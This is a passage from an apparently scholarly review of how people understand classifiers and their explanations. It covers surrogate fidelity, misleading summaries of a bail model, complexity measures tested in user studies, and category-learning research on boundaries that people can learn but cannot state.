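With f = 0.80 and r = 0.945, this gives 0.756 + 0.011, or about 77%. This is only an illustration, because the participants weren't predicting labels and their accuracy at that task may not be 94.5%.

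Independence between the reader's mistakes and the summary's is also a guess. Agreement would be 74.5% if the reader's mistakes all fell where the summary was right, and 85.5% if they all fell where it was wrong, because each mistake would then correct the summary. With more than two classes, errors cancel less often, because the reader's mistake can replace one wrong label with another.

In this example, the summary limits agreement more than the reader does. Raising the summary's fidelity by one percentage point would raise agreement by 0.89 points, while the same improvement in the reader would add only 0.6. Even a perfect reader would agree with the network only 80% of the time. If the network and the reader each label half of the people healthy, 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.53. The kappa would be lower if the network labelled 80% of people healthy.

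### Accurate summaries that use the wrong features

Even a summary with nearly 100% fidelity may not correctly describe what the model relies on. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) give a simple proof. Suppose two features always have the same value in the data. The model outputs yes when the second feature is at least zero, and the summary outputs yes when the first is. The summary has perfect fidelity on the data, but its boundary is at right angles to the model's. If the two features were independent and equally likely to fall above or below zero, the model and the summary would agree only half the time, giving a kappa of 0.

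The researchers then tested whether such summaries would mislead people. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted past jail terms and past failures to appear in court. The researchers built a classifier that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. They then adapted MUSE to produce summaries that left out chosen features or favoured others.

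In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier or one of three summaries. The researchers asked these students whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions past jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
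| A summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| A summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| A summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the gap between roughly 10% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. Differences in fidelity can't explain it either. The students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, yet the reasons they gave were mainly about whether race and gender appeared. The experiment measured trust rather than descriptions of the boundary, but a student who relied on the last summary would have described the classifier without mentioning the features it used.

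Someone could also use this summary to make a good copy of the classifier, since it matches the classifier's label for 98.2% of defendants in the held-out data. The copy would be unreliable on data where race and gender relate differently to the other features. A description can therefore let someone reproduce a model's behaviour on familiar inputs while describing its boundary incorrectly.

TREPAN would have a better chance of detecting this kind of substitution. It draws the value of each feature separately when it generates inputs, so some of its queries would give two normally identical features different values. MUSE checks its rules only against recorded cases, where the two never differ. The drawback of TREPAN's approach is that some of its queries test combinations that may never occur in practice.

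Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people explore several summaries. With MUSE, a user can ask for race and gender in the outer conditions, which would show how the model treats different groups. Only one of the six students who explored the bail classifier this way trusted it. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show that the approach works, and the approach depends on the user suspecting the right features.

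### Reading too much into a faithful explanation

People can also draw false conclusions from an entirely accurate explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The researchers used logistic regression and decision trees, which are simple enough to explain without a surrogate, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader or the form of the explanation.

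The models used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to label people as being at high or low risk of a disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each feature was, a counterfactual, the model itself, and a picture of the decision surface. The picture showed how one person's label would change as two features varied and the other five stayed fixed. For logistic regression, the boundary in the picture is a straight line. For a given pair of features, the line has the same slope for everyone, but its position depends on the person's other five features. Each picture therefore shows only a slice of the boundary, and using it to label someone else can give the wrong label.

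For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about something the explanation showed. With the decision surface, for example, a participant might judge whether raising a person's glucose to 150 and BMI to 40 would change the label to high risk. Participants judged 85% of these first statements correctly for the decision surface, 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for the model itself. Guessing would give 33%. The statements differed between explanations, so some of the gap may be due to easier questions. Still, people seem able to read a boundary well when it is drawn in two dimensions.

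The explanation didn't settle whether the second statement was true, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the decision surface, the statement was that glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven features for this person. The picture couldn't show this, because it left out the other five features, and the researchers had picked the two at random from those the model used. Judging from the paper's regression coefficients, only about a quarter of participants recognised this. Many of the others took the two features in the picture to be the most important, although some may have relied on what they already believed about glucose and disease.

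Participants made the same mistake with counterfactuals, but less often. 39% correctly answered that they couldn't infer which features mattered most. Participants tended to infer from feature importance charts whether raising a feature would raise or lower the risk, which the charts didn't show. People who made this mistake with the charts were significantly more confident than those who avoided it. The difference was not significant for the decision surface.

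A calculation like the one for MUSE would not include these mistakes, because it counts only errors in applying a summary. Someone could read every label in a picture correctly and still describe the model as depending mainly on glucose and BMI. Xuan and colleagues suggest pairing complementary explanations, such as a decision surface and a feature importance chart, but they did not test whether this helps.

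## Do measures of model complexity predict how well people follow a model?

Testing models on people is slow and expensive, so researchers usually count parts of the model instead, such as the rules in a decision set or the questions in a tree, and assume that a model with fewer parts is easier to understand. An algorithm can compute these counts for thousands of candidate models and pick the one with the lowest, but this helps only if the counts predict how people perform. The Stanford experiment gives some reason for doubt, since students described the decision list far less accurately than the decision set, even though the list had slightly fewer rules.

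### What slows people down in a decision set

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of decision sets and measured how well people could use them. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand to recommend meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the alien is calm, or if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy.

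Each participant took one of six experiments, which tested three kinds of complexity in each of the two domains:

- Size: the decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- Intermediate concepts: the rules used 1, 3 or 5 "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that can recur in several rules. The researchers either spelled out the combination each time or defined it once and gave it a name.
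- Repeated terms: each feature of the alien in question appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they said whether a given change to one of the alien's features would alter the verification answer.

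The researchers analysed data from only 367 of the 900 participants, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on response time, based on correct answers only.

| Change | Medicines | Meals | Effect over the whole range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 | 8 to 9 seconds |
| One more output term | +2.4 | +1.6 | 5 to 7 |
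| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 | about 24 |
| One more repetition of the alien's features | +1.9 | +0.9 | 3 to 6, not significant |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 | |

New concepts therefore cost the most time, followed by size, with repetition last. (The paper's text describes the effects of size as significant only for meals. By the p-values in its own table, they are significant only for medicines once one corrects for the 66 tests the researchers ran.)

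None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers attribute this to having told participants to put accuracy before speed, which made them slower on harder models rather than less accurate. But the estimates are also imprecise. If people were right 90% of the time with one concept, the estimate for medicines implies about 89% with five, and the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 85%. Longer outputs had the largest estimated effect on accuracy, with three more terms lowering it from 90% to about 86%. The three kinds of complexity are therefore ranked by their effect on response time, and the ranking might not hold for mistakes.

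Some of the effect of new concepts may come from the experiment's design. The technical report *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) explains that participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer. But the alien's features appeared no more often in longer decision sets than in shorter ones, so participants could skim much of the extra text. A concept that participants could ignore might have no more effect than an ordinary line.

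The researchers also wrote only one decision set for each combination of levels and used the same logical structures in both domains. If the set with five concepts was unusually awkward, it was awkward for both meals and medicines. The agreement between the domains shows that the subject matter made little difference, but other decision sets might give different results.

Named concepts slowed people down by 8 to 13 seconds, even though the logic was identical. The researchers had expected them to help. They suggest that a separate definition may make the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to work out the answer from one long line. A complexity measure that counts only the logic would not capture this effect.

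The result for repeated terms is relevant to overlap, which Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to minimise in their decision sets. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry less about this and more about length and new concepts. But rules can share terms without overlapping. "Smoker and over 50" and "smoker and under 30" both mention smoking, but nobody satisfies both. The experiment shows at most that looking through several mentions of a feature takes little time. It doesn't show how well people follow a model when two rules apply and give different labels.

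The counterfactual task comes closest to testing knowledge of a decision boundary, and it was the hardest. In the experiments on size, it took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation. The estimates imply that if people got 90% of simulation questions right, they would get only 62% to 69% of counterfactual questions right. Lage and colleagues propose using the quicker simulation task in future studies, because the kinds of complexity ranked in the same order on both tasks. The simulation task is reasonable for comparing decision sets, but its scores would considerably overstate how well people know where the answer changes.

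### Counting operations

Lines and concepts exist only in rule-based models. Slack and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for any model, so they counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path ends there, and making the comparison. Their two worked examples have 17 operations for a path of five questions and 32 for a path of ten, which fits

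operations = 3 × questions + 2.

The loan classifier that outputs yes when x > 0.5 and y > 0.4 is a small decision tree. It first checks whether x is above 0.5. For half of the applicants it isn't, and the tree outputs no after 5 operations. For the other half, the tree also checks y, which brings the total to 8, so the average is 6.5 operations per applicant.

For logistic regression, one can count the steps in the worksheet that participants filled in. Suppose the model outputs yes when x + y > 1, so both weights are 1 and the constant is −1. The steps are:

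1. Multiply each feature by its weight (2 operations).
2. Add the results (1).
3. Add the constant to get a total, t (1).
4. Convert t to a probability, 1/(1 + 2.7^(−t)), by changing the sign, raising 2.7 to that power, adding 1 and dividing (4).
5. Compare the probability with 0.5 (1).

That makes 9 operations, or 2d + 5 with d features. (This leaves out looking up values, so it isn't quite comparable to the count for the tree.) But the probability is above 0.5 exactly when t is above 0, so a person could skip step 4 and compare t with 0, which gives the same boundary in 5 operations. The operation count therefore depends on how someone writes the procedure down, as well as on the classifier.

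Each of the 930 participants worked with all three types of model, which came from synthetic datasets with two, three or five features. Accuracy with logistic regression fell between accuracy with trees and accuracy with neural networks:

| Model | Right on the original input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
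| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues found that people took longer when a model needed more operations. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose among decision trees, but not among logistic regression models or among neural networks, perhaps because the number varied less within each of those two types. Their ranges also didn't overlap, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operations from the effect of model type for those two.

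The number of steps in a worksheet seems to be a poor guide to how accurately people follow different types of model. Counted by hand in the same way, the worksheet for a two-feature neural network has 47 steps, compared with 9 for logistic regression. With five features, the counts would be 65 and 15. Yet people were only four percentage points less accurate on the original input with the networks, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance.

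A likely explanation for these results is that some people could follow this kind of worksheet, even a long one, and others never understood it. Slack and colleagues also suspect that some participants didn't understand these tasks. If instead every step carried the same independent risk of a mistake, and anyone who made one ended up with a random answer, we could predict accuracy on the much longer network worksheets from the 64% accuracy for logistic regression, which took about 11 steps on average. The prediction would be almost exactly 50%, but the actual accuracy was 60%.

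The type of operation probably matters too. The total operation count gives the same weight to checking whether −80 is below −64 as to raising 2.7 to a power. People also saw the trees drawn as flow charts and the other models laid out as arithmetic worksheets, which could account for some of the trees' advantage. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) also reports that people found decision trees easier to simulate than neural networks, in models that control a car. This supports the ranking of the two types, but it isn't evidence that operation count explains the ranking.

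In a shorter workshop version of their paper, Slack and colleagues wrote that the count might make it possible to analyse other types of model without a user study. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. In the longer paper, they more cautiously call for further work on whether the measure generalises.

### Using people's response times to choose a model

A different approach is to measure people directly but test only a few well-chosen models. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, set out to find the model M that maximises

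p(X | M) × p(M),

where the first term rewards fitting the data X and the second rewards interpretability. In practice, they kept only models above a chosen accuracy and looked for the most interpretable among them. They scored interpretability on each input as

score = T − average response time,

where T is a time limit, and the score is zero if people take longer than T on average. With a limit of 60 seconds, a model that people can simulate in 20 seconds scores 40. A model's overall score is its average over a sample of inputs. The formula ignores whether people answer correctly, although accuracy in the main experiment was above 85% throughout.

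For each dataset that used decision trees, the researchers trained 500 trees. They tested one on people, then used a statistical model to predict response times for the untested trees, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times. They next tested the tree with the lowest value of

predicted time − uncertainty,

which favours trees that look fast or that they know little about. After each test they updated the predictions, and they repeated this for ten rounds.

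A simulation of the search, run before involving people, used four common proxies for interpretability: the average length of a path, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes in the tree, and the number of features used anywhere in the tree. The best model by one proxy could rank far down by another. If one of the proxies were the true measure of interpretability, estimating it from a small sample of inputs could find a better model than calculating a different proxy exactly. This favours noisy tests on people over exact calculations of the wrong proxy.

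The results with people were suggestive but weak. Seven machine learning researchers answered questions about trees that predicted income from census data, and nine answered questions about trees that identified poisonous mushrooms. Response times fell as the search went on. The search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, but one that had the fewest features for the census data. If that pattern is real, no single measure of complexity is best, even among decision trees. However, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* reports in its appendix that the differences were not statistically significant.

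The appendix also describes a pilot study on Mechanical Turk that shows why researchers prefer counts. On average, 33 people took 31.6 seconds per question using a tree with medium path lengths, and 24 other people took 30.9 seconds using a tree with long paths. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 seconds for the medium paths and 30.3 for the long ones. The results were so noisy that a full run of the search at the same sample sizes would have cost around $1,000 without reliably distinguishing the trees. The small group of researchers gave less noisy results because the same people tested every model.

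The method also extends to neural networks, although the researchers tried this only in simulation. People would see a small tree that approximates the network near a given input. If all nearby inputs get the same label, there is nothing to explain, so the network gets the maximum score for that input. A network with few inputs near its decision boundary can therefore score well even if the boundary is complicated. This scoring makes sense if the goal is to predict typical outputs quickly, but not if it is to find out whether people can describe the boundary.

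### Comparing different kinds of model

Researchers disagree about whether these counts can be compared across families of models. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) compares surrogates by their total number of components (splits for trees, conditions for rules and coefficients for linear models). Billa (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, argues that different families can't be compared directly, and counts components only within one family at a time. The results from Slack and colleagues support Billa's caution, since people did better with trees than with logistic regression for reasons that a count of components doesn't capture.

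The choice of what to count can also favour one type of model. *ConceptTree* (2026) counts only the concepts along the path a tree uses for each prediction, but counts every non-zero weight in the linear model it compares the tree with. A tree seven questions deep, the maximum in that comparison, can contain 127 questions, though no prediction uses more than seven. Counting along the path is fair if someone wants to check one decision, but it understates the tree's complexity if they want to know how the whole model behaves.

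For models that add up the contributions of many rules, *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) proposes counting how many rules apply to an input at once. Based on models refitted to five datasets, the paper argues that this number determines how much effort it takes to trace a prediction. This is plausible because every rule that applies changes the total. But repeated terms added little difficulty for people in the decision sets that Lage and colleagues tested, so a property that matters a great deal in one family of models could hardly matter in another.

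Recent experiments with people compare whole models or ask about preferences, so they support the counts only indirectly. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, a 2026 paper on models that people read from plots, tested 25 people on two models that predict bicycle rentals. One model showed the effect of the hour of day as separate curves, such as one for working days and one for days off. The other used a main curve plus heatmaps for pairs of features. People answered 54% of questions correctly with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The model with curves also tends to need fewer components, and the experiment doesn't show whether people benefited from that or from reading curves instead of heatmaps. Everyone also saw the two models in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the gap.

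*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) reports an exploratory study in which 73 people judged which solutions to an optimisation problem were more interpretable. Their judgements were significantly linked to the solutions' complexity, but such preferences are weaker evidence of how well people follow a model than their performance is. In the 2019 experiments on decision sets, people's difficulty ratings did follow their response times, but Lage and colleagues warn that faster work also meant a higher rate of pay.

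*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that the field should measure cognitive simplicity, in units of concepts the user already thinks with, instead of computational simplicity. On this view, a linear model built on convoluted features can be more opaque than a deep network. This may help explain why named concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments. The concepts were new to the participants and each appeared only twice in the rules, so participants had little chance to benefit from learning the names. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether more familiar or more frequently used concepts would reverse the result.

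### From following a model to describing it

The experiments that tested these counts asked people to apply a model that was in front of them, usually to one input at a time, and none asked people to write a description. The operation count suits the task of applying a model because it covers only the path that one input takes. A tree with ten questions on every path needs 32 operations for any input, but it can have 1,024 endpoints, and a person describing the inputs labelled "yes" may have to combine hundreds of those endpoints.

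Counting all the rules or nodes comes closer to measuring the work of describing a model, but two models with the same count can still differ greatly in how hard they are to describe. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar problem when AI agents, rather than people, tried to recover decision-tree rules that researchers had trained into other models. The depth of the tree didn't fully capture how hard a rule was to recover. The paper therefore also measured how accurately a rule using only one input field could reproduce the full rule, and found that full rules were easier to recover when a one-field rule could reproduce them accurately.

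Tree depth can mislead because an incomplete description may be much more useful for one classifier than for another of the same depth. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. The classifiers "yes when x > 0.5 and y > 0.4" and "yes when exactly one of x and y is above 0.5" both need a tree of depth 2. A reader who notices only x can match the first classifier 80% of the time, but no rule based on a single feature can match the second more than 50% of the time.

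The length of the shortest correct description might be a better proxy for how well people can describe a model. Lage and colleagues cite a 2000 psychology study that found that people's learning of a concept was related to its Boolean complexity, roughly the length of the shortest logical formula that expresses it. But this length depends on the vocabulary available, as the example of the diagonal boundary in the square showed.

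## Category boundaries that people can learn but not state

The diagonal boundary in the square was easy to put into words because both features ran from 0 to 1, so it made sense to add them. Many pairs of features, such as a line's length and its steepness, have no common unit, so their values can't be directly compared. Psychologists who study category learning use such pairs to create boundaries that people can learn to sort by but apparently can't describe. If the psychologists are right, someone could know a classifier's decision boundary well and still score low on describing it.

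### Two kinds of task

In a typical experiment, people see one picture at a time, press a key to put it in category A or B, and then find out whether they were right. Nobody tells them beforehand what separates the categories. The pictures are often discs whose stripes vary in width and angle. *The Categorization Experiment* (Ashby and Valentin, 2018) describes two main ways of defining the categories.

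In a rule-based task, people can do as well as possible by making a separate decision about each dimension and combining the decisions with words like "and" and "or". The simplest version needs only one dimension. If line length x and angle y both run from 0 to 100, the rule might be

A if x > 50, otherwise B.

The boundary is the vertical line x = 50, and in words the rule is "long lines are A".

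In an information-integration task, people do best only if they combine the dimensions before deciding anything. A common version is

A if y > x, otherwise B,

where the boundary is the diagonal y = x. Researchers often make one task from the other by rotating the categories 45 degrees, which keeps the distances between pictures the same. Separate decisions about length and angle can't reproduce the diagonal, for the same reason that a decision set couldn't in the square.

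The best strategy in the diagonal task can be stated exactly as "y > x", so Ashby and Valentin's claim that it is impossible to describe verbally is too strong if taken literally. But a person looking at a line does not see x and y on a shared scale. With rectangles, people can state the same kind of diagonal boundary as "taller than it is wide", because height and width are both lengths. Ashby and Valentin therefore advise experimenters to avoid dimensions with a common unit if they want to distinguish verbal strategies from other kinds.

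Sometimes people lack only a convenient phrase for the boundary they have learned. In another task that Ashby and Valentin describe, a picture belongs to category A if it has at least two of three properties: a blue background, red symbols, and two symbols rather than one. People typically learn this in 80 to 100 trials without explicitly discovering the rule. Yet the rule has the same "at least two of these three" form as some of the questions in TREPAN's trees. Ashby and Valentin also write the rule out with "and" and "or", but the last clause of their version mistakenly puts any picture with two symbols on a yellow background in A, even if the symbols aren't red.

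### Inferring a boundary from people's answers

Decision-bound modelling estimates the boundary a person is using without asking for a description. The researcher writes each candidate strategy as a function h that is positive on the A side of its boundary, zero on the boundary and negative on the B side. For "long lines are A", h = x − 50. For the diagonal, h = y − x. People see imprecisely and waver about where the boundary is, so the model allows for noise:

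P(person answers A) = Φ(h/σ),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. On the boundary the probability is 50%.

Suppose σ is 10 and a picture has x = 60 and y = 45. Someone using "long lines are A" has h = 10 and answers A 84% of the time. Someone using the diagonal has h = −15 and answers A 7% of the time. A few dozen answers to pictures like this would easily show which of the two strategies a person is using. Answers to pictures where both strategies favour the same answer are much less informative.

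A computer then adjusts each strategy's cut-offs, slope and noise to make the person's actual answers as probable as possible. Researchers usually choose the strategy with the lowest value of

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable values, N is the number of answers, and L is the probability of those answers under the strategy. With 100 answers, each extra adjustable value costs about 4.6 points, so a complicated strategy has to fit noticeably better to win.

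If a slanted line fits a person's responses best, researchers usually conclude that the person was using a procedural strategy, meaning one acquired through practice rather than reasoning. But Ashby and Valentin cite evidence that people in these tasks don't learn boundaries, and seem instead to learn which key to press for which sort of picture. Ashby and Valentin treat the fitted line as a statistical tool, and it is a surrogate for the person much as an extracted tree is a surrogate for a network.

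### Telling people the best strategy beforehand

In *When instructions don't help*, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021) tested whether a correct description lets people reproduce a classification. They randomly generated striped discs for each category and had 58 students at a Californian university sort them, with 600 trials each. Each student did one task, with or without instructions. They had planned for 104 students but stopped early because of COVID-19.

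Here x measures how closely packed the stripes are, so a low x means thick stripes, and y is their angle from the horizontal. The categories and instructions were:

- Rule-based: A if x < 75 and y < 75. The students read "Respond A if the lines are thick and tilted; otherwise respond B."
- Information-integration: A if y > x. The students read "Respond A if the lines are more thick than tilted; otherwise respond B."

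All the students learned after each answer whether they were right. Those with instructions also saw a half-second reminder of the strategy after every mistake.

| Task | Instructions | Students | Accuracy in last 50 trials | Best type of strategy, first 100 trials | Best type of strategy, last 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Yes | 14 | 82% | 8 students | 13 students |
| Rule-based | No | 13 | 65% | 1 | 3 |
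| Information-integration | Yes | 15 | 80% | 7 | 12 |
| Information-integration | No | 16 | 80% | 7 | 14 |

(The best type of strategy is an "and" rule for the first task and a slanted line for the second, as inferred by decision-bound modelling.)

Instructions raised final accuracy in the rule-based task by about 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 24. In the information-integration task, the estimated effect was zero, plus or minus 7 points. With equally common categories, these accuracies correspond to a kappa of about 0.3 for the students who had to discover the "and" rule themselves and about 0.6 for the other three groups.

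Without instructions, students did better on the boundary that is hard to state than on the one that is easy to state. Rosedahl and colleagues think this is because people rarely consider "and" rules unprompted. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people sorted 100 lines into two groups in five different ways. Almost every sort used a single dimension rather than an "and" rule. So the instructions gave students in the rule-based task an idea that most would otherwise have missed.

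This also means that the instructions had less room to help in the diagonal task, where accuracy rose by only about 10% between the first and last blocks in both groups. Rosedahl and colleagues reply that the instructions could still have changed the students' strategies. In the first 100 trials, fewer than half of each diagonal group used a slanted line. If the instructions had raised that number to 11 of the 15 students, the difference would have been significant. This reply is reasonable if the modelling identifies strategies correctly.

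### Why a correct instruction didn't help

Both instructions leave out numbers, but the missing numbers are of different kinds. Converted into physical units, the rule-based boundary is at 2.75 stripes per degree of the visual field and an angle of 87.5 degrees. A student who knows that thick, tilted stripes are A can find each cut-off from feedback. The diagonal becomes

A if angle in degrees > 27 × (stripes per degree) + 13.25.

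"More thick than tilted" leaves out the 27, the conversion factor between the two scales, so people can't work out from the instruction how to compare thickness with tilt. Rosedahl and colleagues point out that a robot with measuring instruments could follow it easily once somebody had adjusted the units.

The wording may also have confused people. "More thick than tilted" matches the equation only if "tilted" means leaning away from upright. But the reminder was "Width > Angle is A", and the researchers measured the angle from the horizontal. A student who also measured tilt from the horizontal would have imagined a boundary at right angles to the true one and been right about half the time. Feedback would soon have exposed the mistake, but a clearer definition of tilt might have made the instruction more helpful.

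A judge who knew the equation could mark "more thick than tilted" correct, but this instruction gave these students no measurable benefit. Six hundred corrected answers can teach someone the diagonal whether or not the instruction is any good, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with the instruction but no feedback.

### One learning system or two

Rosedahl and colleagues designed the experiment to test COVIS, short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems". In this theory, one mental system uses working memory to test rules that people can state. Another gradually learns from feedback which response goes with which kind of picture, and verbal explanation can't help it learn. The theory therefore predicts that instructions will help much more with the rule-based task than with the diagonal one.

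The main rival view is that people learn both tasks with one system. Rosedahl and colleagues consider one such theory, ALCOVE, in which people compare each picture with remembered examples and learn how much attention to give each dimension. Both instructions directed attention equally to both dimensions, so under ALCOVE they should have helped equally. The result counts against ALCOVE, but a single system that tests rules would also gain nothing from a rule it couldn't apply. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the usefulness of the instruction than about the number of systems.

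Most of the evidence for two systems comes from dissociations, which are changes to an experiment that affect the two tasks differently. Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl (2019), in *Dissociations between rule-based and information-integration categorization*, count between 25 and 30 of them. Critics have challenged several:

| Change to the experiment | Reported effect | Critics' response |
|---|---|---|
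| A second task that occupies working memory | Harms rule-based learning more | The effect vanished once people who hadn't learned the categories were excluded |
| A few seconds' delay before feedback | Harms only the diagonal task | The effect vanished with a different image during the delay, or with fuller feedback |
| Swapping the response keys | Harms only the diagonal task | The diagonal task is more complex |
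| Showing the category with the picture, instead of feedback afterwards | Harms only the diagonal task | A rule-based task with two relevant dimensions shows the same effect |

The response on delayed feedback comes from four experiments in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (Dunn, Newell and Kalish, 2012). The last response comes from *Feedback can be superior to observational training* (Edmunds, Milton and Wills, 2015). *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* also reports that a memory task harmed both kinds of learning when people sorted sounds, possibly because most participants seemed to use rules in both sorting tasks.

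That possibility is a problem for the whole approach because a dissociation can reveal two systems only if people use different systems for the two tasks, and researchers rely on decision-bound modelling to check that they do.

### Can the modelling identify people's strategies?

In their 2015 study, Edmunds and colleagues asked people to describe how they had sorted the pictures. A substantial number of those whom the modelling classified as using a procedural strategy said they had used a rule, so either the modelling misclassified them or they described their own strategy incorrectly.

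In *Due process in dual process*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills simulated participants with known strategies to measure how often the modelling misidentifies them. When simulated participants applied an "and" rule to diagonal categories, the modelling correctly identified only 48% of them and misclassified 38% as using a slanted line. It correctly identified 83% of those who did use a slanted line.

When the categories needed only one dimension, the modelling misclassified 98% of simulated users of a diagonal strategy as following a one-dimensional rule. This error is less serious than it sounds, because the best slanted line for those categories almost coincided with the vertical boundary, so the two strategies gave nearly the same answers.

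Edmunds and colleagues then used simulated participants, all of whom used rules, to reproduce the main results of a published experiment on delayed feedback. They selected these participants by trial and error to match the published figures. This shows that a single rule-using system could have produced the results, but not that it's the more likely explanation.

In the instruction experiment, 16 students did the diagonal task without instructions, and the modelling classified 14 of them as using a slanted line. If all 16 had been using an "and" rule, the simulated error rates imply that about six would have been classified that way. This is a rough check because the error rates may not apply exactly to different pictures, but misclassified "and" rules probably can't account for most of the 14. More complicated rules might, because Rosedahl and colleagues didn't include any among their candidates.

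Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, showed how much the choice of candidate models matters. They taught 62 students to sort lines into four categories with diagonal boundaries. They then added 125 new lines, without corrective feedback, in regions where rules and diagonal strategies give different answers. They compared 27 models, including rule-based ones such as "short lines are A, long are C, steep are B and flat are D", with a guess when two of these rules conflict.

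A standard analysis, with few candidate models and no new lines, classified 55 of the 62 students (89%) as integrating the dimensions. The fuller analysis found clear evidence of integration for only 30 (48%) and clear evidence of rules for 18. Part of the drop arises because this count leaves out 14 uncertain cases. Assigning every student to the better-fitting type, as the standard analysis does, gives 40 integrators (65%). With a statistic that penalizes complicated models less, the fuller analysis found clear evidence of rules for 34 students and of integration for 18.

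Donkin and colleagues found that many of their students clearly used rules and many clearly didn't, which they regard as evidence against a theory based only on similarity to remembered examples. They add that using several strategies doesn't require several learning systems, and that they have no evidence that people could put all the rules in their models into words.

### Is the diagonal task just harder?

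The critics' most prominent alternative explanation is that people learn both tasks in the same way but find the diagonal one harder, so some changes harm it more. Ashby and colleagues tested this by using 13 existing measures and AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to calculate the difficulty of a matched pair of tasks. The two tasks were equally difficult on ten of the measures, and AlexNet misclassified fewer than 1% of the pictures in each. People, however, learn the rule-based task much faster.

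Only two measures correctly ranked the diagonal task as harder, but they explained just 18% and 2% of the variation in accuracy across 17 other sets of results. The best measure for those results explained 87%, but it rated the matched pair of tasks as equally difficult. Boolean complexity, which works well for rule-based tasks, can't be calculated for a diagonal. Ashby and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still find a single measure that works for both.

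Their evidence from animals is more persuasive. Pigeons and rats learn the two tasks at the same rate, so the arrangement of the pictures doesn't by itself make the diagonal harder to learn. People can even find the diagonal easier. With colour patches that varied in brightness and saturation, they did worst when only saturation determined the category. Most people can't easily attend to saturation while ignoring brightness, so they find even this one-dimensional boundary hard to use as a rule.

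These results show that difficulty doesn't depend only on the geometry of the categories, but they are compatible with a single system in which attending to one familiar dimension at a time is easier. *REFRESH* presents a single-system model of how people favour some dimensions, but describes it as unlikely to explain every dissociation. The number of systems is therefore unsettled, but there is much stronger evidence that people use different strategies.

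Learners also don't need language to find rule-based tasks easier. Rosedahl and colleagues note that macaques and capuchin monkeys, unlike pigeons and rats, learn one-dimensional categories faster than diagonal ones. An easily stated boundary may be easy to learn because people can attend to the right dimension, rather than because they can name it.

### What a low description score can mean

Whether people can sort by a boundary they can't state matters more for measuring interpretability than how many learning systems they have. The instruction experiment suggests they can. Most students ended up using a slanted line, but a one-sentence description of that line didn't help, even though the researchers who wrote it knew the exact equation. A student who had learned the line would be unlikely to write a better description. People can therefore get a low description score because a boundary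 is hard to put into words, even if they have learned it.

But people who write a poor description may not know more than they wrote. Edmunds and colleagues point out that a rule using only one dimension can score around 75% on typical diagonal categories, not far below the 80% that Rosedahl and colleagues' students reached. Someone who writes "thick stripes are A" may be accurately reporting a crude rule. In Donkin and colleagues' experiment, the students who used rules averaged 76% correct on the familiar lines, compared with 79% for those who integrated the dimensions.

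To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask the same person to describe the boundary and to label new inputs for which the description and the true boundary give different answers. If the person's labels follow the true boundary, the description is incomplete. If they follow the description, the person has probably described their rule accurately, but the rule is wrong. The test requires a fairly precise description. Edmunds and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that big items are A and small ones are B, without saying where "big" begins. They also warn that people may invent a rule because they were asked for one.

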